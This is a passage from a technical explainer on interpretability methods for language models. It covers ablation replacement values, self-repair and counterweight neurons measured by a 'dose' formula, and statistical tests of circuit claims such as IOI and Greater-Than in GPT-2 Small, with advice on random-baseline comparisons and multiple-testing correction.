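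None of these replacements contains information about the current prompt, so they all remove the same information. Li and Janson therefore attribute the extra damage to misleading values, which can make later parts of the model treat the prompt as a different one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes their replacement, a tuned constant, among its options for finding circuits. But a tuned constant can also retain information shared by every prompt, so it would have to be tuned on varied instructions too.

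### Backup parts and counterweights

Ablating the eight heads on successes in task B may have little effect even if they normally carry the sorting rule, because other parts of the model can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how, after one attention layer was removed, another layer increased its contribution and made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this by comparing a head's direct contribution with the loss after ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for 0.3, and the loss alone would underestimate the head's contribution by more than half.

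The compensating parts may not be dormant backups. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them already oppose the signal in the intact model, so removing the signal merely removes the opposition. They asked four models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for 53–57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then changed these neurons gradually. If a neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its counterpart with the opposite truth value, setting it to v corresponds to a dose of

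λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2.

A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal. Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on a true statement and 1 on the false version. Ablating the neuron by setting it to zero reverses the signal on the true statement (a dose of −1.5) but strengthens it on the false one (a dose of +1.5).

Within the range from −1 to 1, the contribution of most later parts followed a straight line:

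contribution = constant + γλ.

A part with a negative γ is a counterweight. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. The 81 were selected because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. By contrast, according to Ahmad and colleagues, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* treats self-repair as noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

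A small effect from one ablation is therefore weak evidence that the eight heads are unnecessary. The analyst can ablate the heads at several strengths, or ablate the suspected backup parts along with them. Counterweights would also oppose a signal that the analyst restores, so more failures may depend on these heads than the 62 that were repaired.

### Statistical tests of circuit claims

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned common claims about circuits into five statistical tests. They applied the tests to two circuits built into small models and to four that researchers had found in trained models. Two of those four were the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 Small. The other two came from toy transformers, one for continuing a repeated sequence (induction) and one for completing variable names in Python documentation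 (docstring).

| Test | Question | Which of the four circuits passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Do the circuit and the full model outscore each other equally often? | None |
| Independence | Once the circuit is gone, is the remaining performance unrelated to the original? | Induction |
| Minimality | Does every edge matter more than irrelevant edges added at random? | Induction and docstring |
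| Sufficiency | Is the circuit closer to the full model than random circuits are? | All, but induction and docstring only against smaller random circuits |
| Partial necessity | Does removing the circuit do more damage than removing random edges? | All against edges from outside the circuit, and all but docstring against edges from the whole model |

The two designed circuits passed the first three tests, which are the strictest. The other results show that a circuit can be far better than chance without being complete or minimal. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

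Damage from removal was sometimes an unreliable measure. For IOI and Greater-Than, replacing only the circuit's activations with those from a similar prompt did more damage than replacing the whole model's. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros. A claim that the eight heads are necessary in both tasks should therefore hold with more than one replacement value.

The sufficiency and partial necessity tests suggest a better comparison with random heads, in which the analyst draws 100 random sets instead of one and counts how many the chosen heads beat. The chosen heads must beat at least 96 of the 100 for the analyst to conclude, at the 5% level, that they are better than 90% of random sets. An analyst who tests 20 pairs of tasks at this level should expect about one false positive if none of the pairs has anything in common. The Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues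 use when they test many edges, would lower the threshold for each pair to 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025.

A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test whenever the data fail to show a difference, so passing is weaker evidence than it may appear. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss real differences. Similarly, 62 and 58 repairs do not prove that heads from task A and from the capital-city task work equally well, because the interval for the difference runs from −10 to 18 points. To show that two sets of heads differ by no more than 5 points, the analyst would need about 740 failures, even if both sets repaired exactly 60% of them.
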